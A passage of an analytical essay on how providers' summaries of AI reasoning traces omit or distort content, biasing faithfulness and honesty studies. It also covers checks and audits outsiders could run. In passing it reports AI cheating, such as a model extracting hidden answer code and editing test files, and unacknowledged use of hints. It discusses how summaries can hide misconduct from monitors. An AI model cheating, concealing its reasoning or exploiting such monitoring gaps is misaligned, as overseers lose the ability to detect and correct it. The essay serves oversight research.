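At most, the comparison offers a small hint about whether summaries hide one kind of embarrassing reasoning. AI companies advertise their scores on exams like this one, and might prefer that customers not see a model recite the answer from memory. If Anthropic had instructed its summarizer to hide this, most of the summaries should have left out the early answers, but at least eight of the nine kept them. The pentagon summary looks more suspicious on its own, but an imperfect summarizer would also leave things out occasionally.

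A more useful test would involve tasks on which models misbehave. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A customer would want the summary of such a run to mention this. The 33 mathematics pairs don't show whether it would, because an exam problem gives the model little opportunity to cheat in this way.

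### Is a weaker summarizer to blame?

The researchers think these errors are consistent with a less capable model summarizing the work of a more capable one. Providers have good reason to use a cheap summarizer, since it has to process every trace. A weak model might well not identify 225√3/2 as a failed recollection, and might handle notes about formatting more easily than a case analysis.

The explanation fits, but the researchers did not test it. That would have required giving a stronger summarizer the same traces and instructions, then counting the errors again. Stronger models might make some of the same errors. Even ChatGPT-4o was among the three models that overgeneralized most in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. A dropped hedge is therefore weak evidence that the summarizer was small or cheap.

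The summarizer's instructions could also be responsible. A summarizer told to be brief and to describe what the model is doing might drop "Let me verify by computing" because the next sentence already describes an action. The cheerful tone of the GPT summary may come from an instruction to sound friendly.

A third explanation for the letters problem is that the summarizer may have received only the last piece of the trace. This seems at least as good an explanation as a weak summarizer, because even a fairly weak model's summary of the whole trace should have mentioned counting pairs, which took up most of it. The last piece contained little except notes on presentation, so a summary of that piece alone would probably be about presentation. Anthropic's summarizer may work in pieces like this, but OpenAI has not described how its own system divides a trace.

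The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A provider could fix a weak summarizer by using a better one, and bad instructions by rewriting them. If the software sometimes fails to pass on most of the trace, neither change would help, because the summarizer still wouldn't receive the missing reasoning.

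## When researchers use summaries as data

When researchers count what hundreds of summaries contain, the summarizer's errors become part of a published statistic about the model, where they can mislead more people than an error in a single summary would.

### The hint test

Many studies of chain-of-thought faithfulness use the same kind of test as Young's. The researcher asks the model each question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. The model's score is how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint in cases where the hint changed its answer.

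Young used six kinds of hint, and how often models acknowledged the hint varied widely by kind. Across the 12 models, the lowest rate for any kind was 35.5% and the next lowest was 53.9%. Young scored raw traces, but researchers who test a closed model usually have only summaries, so they count how many summaries mention the hint.

### What a summarizer does to the score

Suppose the model mentions the hint in a share h of its raw traces, and the summary keeps such a mention with probability r. The remaining traces, a share of 1 − h, don't mention the hint, but the summarizer may invent a mention with probability f. Kept mentions then appear in h × r of all summaries and invented ones in (1 − h) × f, so

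observed rate = h·r + (1 − h)·f.

As a made-up example, suppose a model mentions the hint in 40% of its traces (h = 0.40), and the summarizer keeps 75% of those mentions (r = 0.75) and invents one for 2% of the other traces (f = 0.02). Kept mentions then appear in 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% of summaries and invented ones in 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2%, for an observed rate of 31.2%. A perfect summarizer (r = 1, f = 0) would give the same rate for a model that mentioned the hint in only 31.2% of its traces, so a researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from the observed rate alone.

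If the hint influenced every answer in the sample, a fully faithful model would score 100%. In the example, the model accounts for 60 of the missing 68.8 points and the summarizer for 8.8. Anyone who mistook the summaries for the raw text would attribute all 68.8 points to the model.

A researcher who knew r and f could correct the score by solving the equation for h:

h = (observed rate − f) ÷ (r − f).

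Without them, the uncertainty is large. If f is 0.02 and r could be anything from 0.50 to 0.95, an observed rate of 31.2% is consistent with any h from about 31% to 61%.

The summarizer may also keep some kinds of remarks more often than others. One trained to leave out disallowed content might drop a remark about stolen information more often than a remark about the user's opinion. The summaries would then underreport the model's use of stolen information relative to its use of the user's opinion, even if the raw chains of thought included both kinds of remark equally often.

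Empty summaries also lower r. Raina and colleagues declined to score GPT-5.4's summaries, and with one prompt, half of the summaries they received were empty. If a hint test had counted those as not mentioning the hint, r could not have exceeded 0.5 with that prompt.

### How a ranking can reverse

A constant error might not matter much to researchers who only want to know which of two models acknowledges hints more often. But different companies use different summarizers, so the error may vary between models. The table shows two invented models, with f set to zero.

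| Model | Raw traces that mention the hint (h) | Mentions the summary keeps (r) | Summaries that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 36% |

Model A acknowledges the hint more often, but model B gets the higher score. This happens whenever B's advantage in r is proportionally larger than A's advantage in h. Here B's summarizer keeps mentions at 1.5 times the rate of A's, while A acknowledges the hint only 1.25 times as often as B.

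If two models had the same r and f, with r greater than f, summaries would preserve their order but shrink the gap between them. With r = 0.75 and f = 0.02, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.3. Comparisons within one company are therefore safer than comparisons between companies, but even a shared summarizer may handle one model's terse notes worse than another's full sentences.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) provides some data on how much r can vary. It compares the thinking of open-weight models with their answers in the same hint tests. The answers left out 55.4% of the acknowledgments found in the thinking, so r is about 0.45 if we treat the answer as a summary. For two of the models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, the answers left out more than 90%, which puts r below 0.10. Invented mentions seem to be rare, since only 0.5% of cases had an acknowledgment in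 the answer but not in the thinking.

Models do not write their answers to report their reasoning, so a real summarizer probably keeps more of that reasoning than an answer does. Still, r varies between these models by far more than it takes to reverse a ranking.

### Claude Haiku 4.5's honesty scores

In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden ran a hint test that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored the model's honesty and faithfulness from the summarized reasoning that Anthropic's API returned. According to an anonymous follow-up, *Validating the Impact of Summarized Chain-of-Thought on Honesty and Faithfulness Scores*, Walden expected the summaries to change the scores only slightly because the instructions explicitly asked the model to put its use of hints into words, but nobody could confirm this without the full chains of thought.

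Walden's expectation is reasonable. A model that follows such an instruction will probably spend a sentence or more on the hint, and a summarizer that keeps the main ideas is likely to keep that mention. The argument is weaker when the model mentions the hint in only half a sentence. Anthropic also gave conflicting accounts in 2025 of how it served Haiku 4.5, so some of the text may have been raw rather than summarized.

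The title's accusation of lying makes the kind of evidence behind each score important. If a summary does not mention the hint, the model may have admitted to using it and the summarizer may have left that out. A flat denial in the summary is stronger evidence against the model, because the summarizer could only have introduced it by making it up or badly distorting the trace. A denial in the final answer is stronger still, since the summarizer does not write the answer.

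Comparisons with older Claude models are riskier. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time. That model's API returned raw text. Suppose a newer Claude acknowledged hints equally often, but researchers read its reasoning through the summarizer in the first example. Its score would be 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.02, or about 20%, and it would seem less honest than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

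### A simulation with no Claude in it

The anonymous follow-up tries to estimate how large the error in Haiku's scores could be. It uses synthetic traces instead of Claude's reasoning or summaries. Each trace is a sequence of 50 to 500 labeled tokens, some of which count as mentions of the hint. A simulated summarizer deletes tokens, keeping the important ones with a fixed probability, and the program compares the scores before and after for 5,000 traces at each setting.

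When the summarizer cut the text to a third and kept 90% of the important tokens, the average error was 0.031 for honesty and 0.047 for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retention affected the error more than length did. At the same compression, keeping 70% of honesty tokens instead of 95% raised the average honesty error from 0.019 to 0.091. This fits the formula for the observed rate, which includes the chance of keeping a mention but not the summary's length.

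*Validating the Impact of Summarized Chain-of-Thought on Honesty and Faithfulness Scores* concludes that these results support Walden's expectation, but they do so only if Anthropic's summarizer resembles the simulated one at its milder settings. In the study of recovered traces, Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. At that compression, the simulated errors rise to 0.058 and 0.089, even with 90% retention. To keep errors below 0.05 in 95% of cases, the summarizer would need to retain 94% of the honesty tokens and 92% of the faithfulness tokens.

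The worst figures, 0.142 and 0.198, are for ten-to-one compression. The abstract reports them at 60% retention, but the results table reports them at 90%, so it is unclear whether heavy compression alone produces errors this large.

A simulation like this can show what would follow from a given retention rate and how high the rate must be for a score to be usable, but it cannot establish the actual rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the open question.

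Two of its assumptions also make summaries look safer than they may be:

- **Independent losses.** The simulated summarizer decides separately whether to keep each mention. If a trace contains five mentions and each has a 60% chance of surviving, all five disappear only about 1% of the time. A real summarizer that treats remarks about the hint as digressions might drop all of them together, which at the same rate would happen 40% of the time. The finding that longer traces are safer depends on this assumption.
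- **An unusual honesty score.** The score is the share of a trace's hint mentions that are honest. If a trace has five honest mentions and the summary keeps one, both score 100% and the simulation records no error.

The follow-up acknowledges the first problem. It also points out that real summarizers work with meanings, so they may preserve an idea even when they drop the original words. This could make real summaries better than the simulated ones.

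### Summaries mistaken for raw text

Walden knew that the Haiku text was summarized, but other researchers have treated Claude's summaries as raw reasoning. For example, in *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) surveyed what 55 reasoning models return through OpenRouter. They classed 35 as returning the raw trace, including Anthropic's Claude and every open-weight reasoning family they tested. They found that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models and xAI's Grok return only summaries and encrypted text.

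The entry for Claude contradicts Anthropic's documentation. Shiromani and Richter call the Claude model in their experiments "claude-opus". Every Opus model with extended thinking belongs to the Claude 4 generation or later, and Anthropic's API returns summaries for those models. Therefore, fewer than 35 models probably return raw text.

The mistake is understandable because the survey identified raw traces by a format label, "reasoning.text", that Claude's summaries probably carried. Anthropic delivers those summaries in the same field that once held Sonnet 3.7's raw reasoning. In one comparison, a monitor caught 3 of the 5 cases whose thinking Shiromani and Richter classed as raw and 5 of the 9 with summaries, but these samples are tiny, and four of the five "raw" cases were Claude's.

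Two other papers make the same claim about Claude. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning through the API and a summary in the app. The error is partly understandable, because Anthropic's system card for that model said users would see most thought processes in full. The error in *Beyond Training* (2026) is harder to defend. The paper describes a setting called "enabled" as returning the raw chain of thought, although in Anthropic's guide that value only turns thinking on. It then contrasts Anthropic, which "chose transparency", with OpenAI, which "chose abstraction". Both companies return summaries, so much of that contrast is unfounded.

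*When the Chain Breaks* also presents a tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning, and says the tool can work on summaries, though in less detail. But an error in a summary may come from the summarizer rather than the model. For example, in Opus 4.8's summary for the exam problem about points in a plane, such a tool would find two conflicting areas for one region, a contradiction that the summarizer created.

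Sometimes a study doesn't specify what kind of text it used. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) draws conclusions from the visible reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without stating whether it was raw or summarized. Its findings are not all equally exposed to the problem:

- Claude declined to answer about 15% of the time with thinking on and 7.7% with it off. This count comes from the answers, so the summarizer cannot have affected it.
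- In the cases where only the thinking version declined, Claude's reasoning usually began by noting that it might need to search for information. This is fairly safe, because Anthropic's summaries for that generation were most detailed in their first few lines.
- Gemini's reasoning and its answers were consistently overconfident. This is the least safe, since a summarizer that turned guesses into facts would have made the reasoning sound as certain as the answers.

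Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers too often treat different kinds of reasoning text as interchangeable. They distinguish four tiers of access: the model's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown to the user. They point out that summarizing can remove hedges, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure these effects, since their experiments used open-weight models.

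Li and colleagues propose that every study state which tier it examined and mark each link in its argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. For Haiku 4.5's scores, the link from the raw trace to the summary would be marked "assumed", and any conclusion about the model would depend on that assumption. This disclosure would stop later papers from citing the scores as if they came from raw text, though it would not improve the data.

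Researchers who need raw text can choose other models. According to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026), the interfaces for the Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the reasoning text. However, results from these models may not apply to Claude or GPT.

### People who read traces and people who read summaries

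The best way to measure how much information a study loses by using summaries is to score the same cases from both the summary and the raw chain of thought. Two experiments did nearly this, but they tested how well people used the text rather than how often it mentioned a hint.

In the smaller one, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026) showed high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong. Some also saw R1's raw trace, and others saw a summary of it written by GPT-4o-mini.

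| What participants saw | Judged correctly | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Answer and summary | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Answer and raw trace | 60.4% | 76.0% |

With 25 people in each group, the 4.2-point gap between the trace and the summary is only about eight judgments, which could easily be chance. The gap also came entirely from trace readers accepting more right answers. Since half the answers were wrong, we can work out from the table that trace readers rejected about 45% of the wrong answers and summary readers about 48%, so the gap is not evidence that the trace helped people find mistakes. Palod and colleagues conclude that raw traces persuade people without informing them.

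In the larger experiment, reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 participants solved ten problems like those on the American law school admission test. Participants who saw a summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer. The full-trace group saw the trace before the answer, while the summary group saw the summary and answer together, so any difference between those two groups could come from the timing as well as the text.

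Neither result measures summary fidelity. A summary could report the trace perfectly and still not help anyone solve a logic problem.

Automated monitors used to compare summaries with raw traces can score well without using the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested how well monitors find errors in 237 physics solutions. For comparison, it included a simple rule that flagged a solution whenever the final answer was wrong. The rule's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on faulty and sound solutions, was 0.888, where guessing would score 0.5. But it caught none of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The rule would score just as well on summaries that kept the final answer and lost the argument. A useful comparison of summaries with raw traces therefore needs cases in which the final answer doesn't reveal whether the reasoning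 is sound.

Faithfulness rates also depend on the classifier used to measure them. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applies three automated classifiers to the same hint-test traces and reports faithfulness rates that span 12.9 percentage points, more than the 8.8 points lost to the summarizer in the first example. The two errors can also combine, because one of the classifiers looks for 38 fixed text patterns and could miss an acknowledgment that the summary kept but reworded.

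### When a summary is warning enough

A summarizer that loses a quarter of all admissions still reports the other three quarters. For someone deciding which answers to investigate, this may be enough. How far they can trust a warning depends on how often the summarizer invents one:

share of warnings that are genuine = h·r ÷ (h·r + (1 − h)·f).

With the values from the first example, this is 0.30 ÷ 0.312, or about 96%. But if the researcher is looking for something that appears in only 1% of traces, about 27% of the same summarizer's warnings would be genuine.

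Even these warnings could be useful, but only if investigators can check them against something other than the summary. In 10,000 runs, 100 traces would contain the behavior and 273 summaries would mention it, 75 of them correctly. An investigator who checked the files the model changed in those 273 runs could find three quarters of the cases by examining less than 3% of the runs.

A summary that doesn't mention a hint tells a researcher less about the trace than one that does. In the first example, 68.8% of summaries do not mention the hint, but in about one in seven of those cases the trace did. A researcher could use the summaries to show that a model's traces sometimes disclose the use of hints, but not to show that a particular trace left it out.

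The defense fails if the summarizer drops the remarks the researcher is looking for. An average r of 0.75 could include a value near zero for remarks about deceiving the user. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), 8 of 9 summaries kept an answer that the model had stated before deriving it. But a provider has much less reason to remove an early answer than a plan to mislead a customer.

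## How outsiders could check a summary

Researchers need both the summary and the trace of the same response to measure directly how often a summarizer keeps a mention of a hint. Ordinary customers don't get both, but they can still catch some errors.

### Comparing the summary with the answer and the log

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* recommends flagging any divergence between a model's thinking and its answer as possible omitted reasoning. Customers can apply the same rule to summaries. Suppose the summary ends with the model choosing one repair, but the answer contains another. The summarizer may have misreported the choice or left out a late change of mind, or the model may have departed from its own reasoning. The customer can see that something is wrong but can't tell which of these happened.

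When the model works as an agent, the customer can also check the summary against the log, where software records each command the agent runs and each file it opens. The log is better evidence because neither the model nor the summarizer writes it. In the invented calendar example, the summary describes checking the program's documentation. If the log shows that the agent never opened the documentation, that description is false. The summarizer may have made it up, or the model may have falsely claimed in its trace to have checked.

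A log can also reveal omissions. If the agent edited the test file and the summary mentions only repairing a loop, the customer should look at the edit. But guesses, doubts and rejected plans usually don't appear in a log, so this check works for what the agent did but not for most of what it considered.

The result also depends on who does the checking. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. The benefit of seeing summaries and traces varied substantially with the reader's strength and with whether the reader could see the prompt. An AI judge that checks summaries should therefore receive the prompt too, and a weak judge's failure to find a contradiction is little evidence that the summary is faithful.

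### Changing the question

Customers can also run their own version of the hint test. For example, a customer could ask several times which clause of a contract is riskiest, then ask several more times, adding that their lawyer is worried about clause 4. If the model usually picks clause 7 without this remark and clause 4 with it, the customer can check whether the summaries mention the lawyer.

Li and colleagues used pairs of this kind to test open-weight models on factual questions, with and without a hint from an authority. In a small set of cases, a monitor correctly separated the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but so did a rule based only on the final answer. The customer should therefore score whether the summary mentions the lawyer, not whether a reader can tell that the answer changed.

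As in any hint test on a closed model, a summary may omit the hint because the model never mentioned it in the raw chain of thought or because the summarizer left it out. A mention is more informative, but if the summarizer also receives the prompt, it could have taken the hint from there.

A partial solution is to change something the model can hardly use without writing it down. In a long calculation with 12 unusual numbers, a correct answer is good evidence that the trace contains all 12. If the summary includes only four, the summarizer probably dropped the others. Outsiders can use this to estimate roughly how much the provider's real summarizer keeps, but only for harmless content.

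Another variation tests whether the stated method predicts the model's answer to a changed question. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tried this with visible traces on school-level mathematics problems. The test refuted 83.6% of the traces that led to wrong answers, but also 45.5% of those that led to right ones. A refutation is therefore only 1.84 times as likely when the answer was wrong as when it was right. If half of the traces led to wrong answers, a refuted trace has about a 65% chance of being one of them.

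This test would probably produce more false alarms with a summary, because a sound method can fail on the new question if the summarizer drops a step.

### Comparing lengths

Outsiders can measure how heavily a summary compresses the trace by dividing the billed reasoning tokens by the summary's length in tokens. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found a ratio of about five to one for Claude. At that ratio, at most about a fifth of the trace could appear word for word in the summary, though the summary could cover more or less than a fifth of the trace's content.

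Customers could also record the ratio for the same set of prompts every month. A sudden change would suggest that the provider had replaced the summarizer, rewritten its instructions or changed the model, which would be useful to know when comparing summaries over time.

Customers may also want to check the billed token count, since it comes from the provider. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents PALACE, a system that estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from only the prompt and the answer. The paper gives the example of a benchmark run that cost $66,772, with more than 60% of that going to hidden reasoning. Overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could have cost the customer over $12,000. PALACE can give customers reason to suspect a bill, but it does not estimate what the reasoning contained.

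### Testing summarizers on visible traces

A researcher can read an open-weight model's traces and run a summarizer on them. The researcher marks or plants items in each trace, such as an abandoned approach, a guess or a remark about cheating, then counts how many appear in the summary to measure its coverage of those items. The researcher can also measure support by checking whether the trace backs up each sentence of the summary.

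*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) includes a measurement of this kind. A small model worked through a series of problems in order. After every 2,048 tokens of reasoning, a second model summarized the work so far in at most 128 tokens. Of these summaries, 51.8% stated which problems were done. After the researchers trained the second model with feedback only from the first model, the share rose to 90.0%.

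The untrained summarizer left out a basic fact about half the time, even though the solving model needed that fact to continue. Training nearly eliminated the omission, so a provider could probably also train a summarizer to rarely omit warnings or failed attempts. But these summaries were far shorter relative to the reasoning than Claude's, and the summarizer was a small open model, so the 51.8% should not be applied to a commercial product.

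Researchers can use a prompt from *Averaging Bias* (2026) to measure how well the source supports a summary. The prompt gives an AI judge the source document and one sentence of the summary. The judge accepts the sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it, and rejects it when in doubt.

Reasoning traces contain guesses and claims that are later abandoned, so the judge should also check whether a claim was tentative and whether it still stood at the end of the trace. Otherwise, if a trace gives an area as 225√3/2 and then replaces it, the judge might accept a summary that reports 225√3/2 as the area, because the number is in the source. Under the prompt, the judge also accepts phrases with no factual content, such as "In summary", but these should not count toward support.

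People should check a sample of the judge's decisions. In *R3* (2025), which used shortened DeepSeek-R1 traces as training data, five annotators reviewed about 2% of one dataset. The traces scored 2.9 out of 3 for factual correctness and 2.8 for coherence. The annotators were grading the reasoning itself, so a shortened trace could score well on both while leaving out every mistake the model made along the way.

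Outsiders could also compare developers' summaries with summaries written by people. For ordinary documents, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries beat the average of five models on faithfulness, with a win rate of 0.68. When the models revised their own summaries, the human win rate fell to 0.64. The paper suggests that the models tended to drop content they treated as uncertain, which sometimes reduced coverage. This may be worthwhile for a news article, but in a reasoning trace the uncertain content may be what the reader is looking for.

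Researchers who run their own summarizer can also investigate why it left something out. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified 5,640 chains of thought that three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote before summarizing a text. The paper notes that two models can produce identical unfaithful summaries through entirely different reasoning. In one of its categories, the model reasons toward a faithful summary and then writes an unfaithful one. Reading the summarizer's own reasoning could therefore help researchers distinguish ordinary omission from sanitization, although that reasoning may be unfaithful too.

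None of these tests uses OpenAI's, Google's or Anthropic's own summarizer. Researchers can get closer by imitating one. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) includes a prompt for summarizing visible traces in the style of GPT-5 mini's summaries, with two of that model's summaries as examples. The prompt specifies a first-person, present-tense account that keeps the order of the original trace.

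An imitation like this can copy the style, but its instructions are guesses. For example, this prompt includes a rule against restating the final answer unless the reasoning naturally ends with it. A summarizer that followed this rule might hide that the model had started with the answer, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the real summarizer has such a rule.

### Full access by arrangement

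A customer with access to full thinking, which Anthropic once offered as Developer Mode, could count omissions and distortions in the provider's summaries. The customer would need both the trace and the summary of the same response. If the provider returns the trace instead of the summary, the customer has nothing to compare it with, and running the prompt again to get a summary would produce a new trace.

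Some outside evaluators already have access to raw chains of thought. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR was assessing the risk from AI agents inside the companies, where the summaries shown to customers matter little.

Such access is far from standard. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A definition could include access to matched pairs of traces and summaries.

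### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The team has six members and can publish without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

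A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table lists what each has publicly agreed to examine.

| Evaluator | Company | Task |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of its monitoring planned |
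| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether their reasoning about it would be detectable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training |

None of these tasks compares customers' summaries with the raw traces. The closest is the last of the four areas in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which covers whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. That presumably means detectable by OpenAI's own monitors, which don't have to rely on summaries. An evaluator could therefore find that subversion is easy to detect in the raw text even if customers see no sign of it in the summaries.

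Transluce may be in the best position to add a comparison of summaries with raw chains of thought. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access, and it will report which requests OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results on internal-only models, but customers see summaries only from released models.

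Redactions would affect the evidence behind a fidelity score more than the score itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A company would have little reason to remove a finding such as "12 of 300 summaries contained a distortion", because it reveals almost nothing about how the model reasons. But the company might well keep the 12 traces secret, and readers would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what counts as a distortion.

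OpenAI's rules allow some of this. According to the rules quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers still consider the program far weaker than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

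### Committing to a trace before the audit

An evaluator who receives traces from a provider has to trust that they are the original texts. A commitment scheme reduces the need for this trust. It relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a different one. Recovering a long text from its hash, or finding a second text with the same hash, is practically impossible.

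For reasoning summaries, the scheme could work as follows:

1. The model generates a trace and the summarizer writes the summary.
2. The provider adds a secret random number to the trace and computes the hash of the two together. The random number stops people from guessing a short trace and checking the guess against the hash.
3. The provider sends the customer the summary and the hash. After this, it cannot swap the trace for another without detection.
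4. Later, an auditor picks a random sample of responses, and the provider gives the auditor their traces and random numbers.
5. The auditor recomputes each hash. If it matches, the auditor compares the trace with the summary the customer received and measures coverage and support.

The provider must not know in advance which responses the auditor will examine, or it could use a better summarizer for those. The auditor could send requests from ordinary accounts and later examine only the responses to them. This would also keep other customers' private conversations out of the audit, though the auditor's prompts might not resemble those customers' prompts.

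A matching hash proves that the trace has not changed since the provider committed to it, but not that the model wrote it. A dishonest provider could doctor the trace before committing to it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) addresses the related problem of whether a provider ran the model it claims to run. The provider publishes a hash of the model, then records and commits to the scores from which the model picked each token. An auditor checks random requests with verifiable computation, a cryptographic method for proving that a computer ran a calculation correctly. The records take up only about 1 KB per token, or roughly 20 MB for a trace of 20,000 tokens. Combining this method with hashes of the traces could make it much harder to pass off a doctored trace as genuine.

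### Proposals for auditing hidden tokens

Researchers first proposed commitments for hidden reasoning as a way to check bills. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the provider converts each reasoning token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for blocks of tokens. The provider hashes these embeddings, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. The auditor receives this hash and can use it to verify any token's embedding without seeing the others.

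By default, an audit starts with 30% of the blocks and samples 10% of the tokens in each, which comes to 3% of the trace. A small neural network then checks whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. In tests with DeepSeek-R1 traces, the system detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts while revealing less than 4% of the tokens. When the provider had forged only 10% of the tokens, the detection rate was 40.1%.

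*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that commitments need the provider's cooperation and don't reliably detect padding that looks like genuine reasoning. The semantic checks in *CoIn* are meant to catch such padding.

An auditor could adapt these checks to summaries by comparing each block with the summary instead of the answer. Blocks with no close match in the summary would suggest omissions, and the auditor would have to read very little of the trace. But embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, so "Maybe the time zone causes the error" and "The time zone causes the error" would probably look very similar, and the method could miss guesses reported as facts. To catch those, the auditor needs to read whole traces, though only for a small sample of responses.

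### How many pairs to open

If a share p of summaries contains a distortion, the chance that n randomly chosen pairs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

The auditor needs 59 pairs if p = 5% and 299 if p = 1%. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is about 3 ÷ p.

Conversely, an auditor who finds no distortions in 59 random pairs can be 95% confident that the distortion rate is below about 5%. The auditor could get this useful result from a few days of reading, without needing a company's full cooperation for months.

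Estimating how common distortions are takes more reading than finding one. To measure a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, an auditor needs around 456 pairs of summaries and raw chains of thought. Auditors also miss some distortions. If they notice only 80% of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the number of pairs needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one distortion rises from 59 to 74.

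Omissions of rare content are harder to detect. Suppose one trace in 100 contains a remark about cheating and the summarizer drops half of these remarks. Only 0.5% of pairs then show the omission, so an auditor needs 598 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. Searching the raw traces for such remarks first would be far more efficient. Among traces that contain one, five pairs give a better than 95% chance of finding an omission. But the search has to be reliable, and someone other than the provider should choose the search terms or check a random sample of the traces the search rejects.

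### What providers could publish

Providers could make several of these checks easier without showing anyone a trace. The simplest step is to label summarized text as a summary in the data itself. Three weeks after the release of Claude 4, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post calling for better access, still listed Anthropic as showing its models' full reasoning. Adding a version number for the summarizer would be nearly as simple, and researchers would then know when their old measurements might no longer apply.

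The summarizer's instructions would be more informative. *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on teaching models to manage long reasoning, prints a prompt that tells the summarizer to keep assumptions, key results and "important rejected attempts". The prompt forbids inventing facts or repairing mistakes, and sets a target of about 10% of the original length, with a limit of 20%. If a provider published similar rules, a developer who found an important failed attempt missing would know that the summarizer had made an error rather than followed its instructions. The rule against repairs matters for debugging, because a summarizer that silently corrects the model's arithmetic hides the bug.

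A summarizer may not follow its published instructions, and it may also have learned from training to leave things out. Providers should therefore publish coverage and support scores, ideally with separate figures for guesses, failed attempts and signs of misconduct. OpenAI has set a partial precedent by releasing the code for its monitorability metric and most of the datasets from its monitorability tests. Outsiders could check a fidelity score more easily if the provider released the scoring rules and let an auditor repeat the test on a random sample.

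Labels, version numbers and scores contain no reasoning, so the companies' usual objections to showing the reasoning, that competitors could copy it and that it may be unsafe, are not good reasons to withhold them. Publishing the summarizer's full instructions is slightly riskier because someone could use them to word a request that gets forbidden content past it. A provider could keep the detailed list of banned topics secret and still disclose the kinds of content it removes, such as dangerous instructions and insults.

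The objections apply more strongly to opening the traces themselves, but a random audit exposes very few of them. An auditor who opens the traces for 300 of a million responses sees 0.03% of them, far too few to be of much use for training a rival model. The auditor can also read unsafe passages under a confidentiality agreement.

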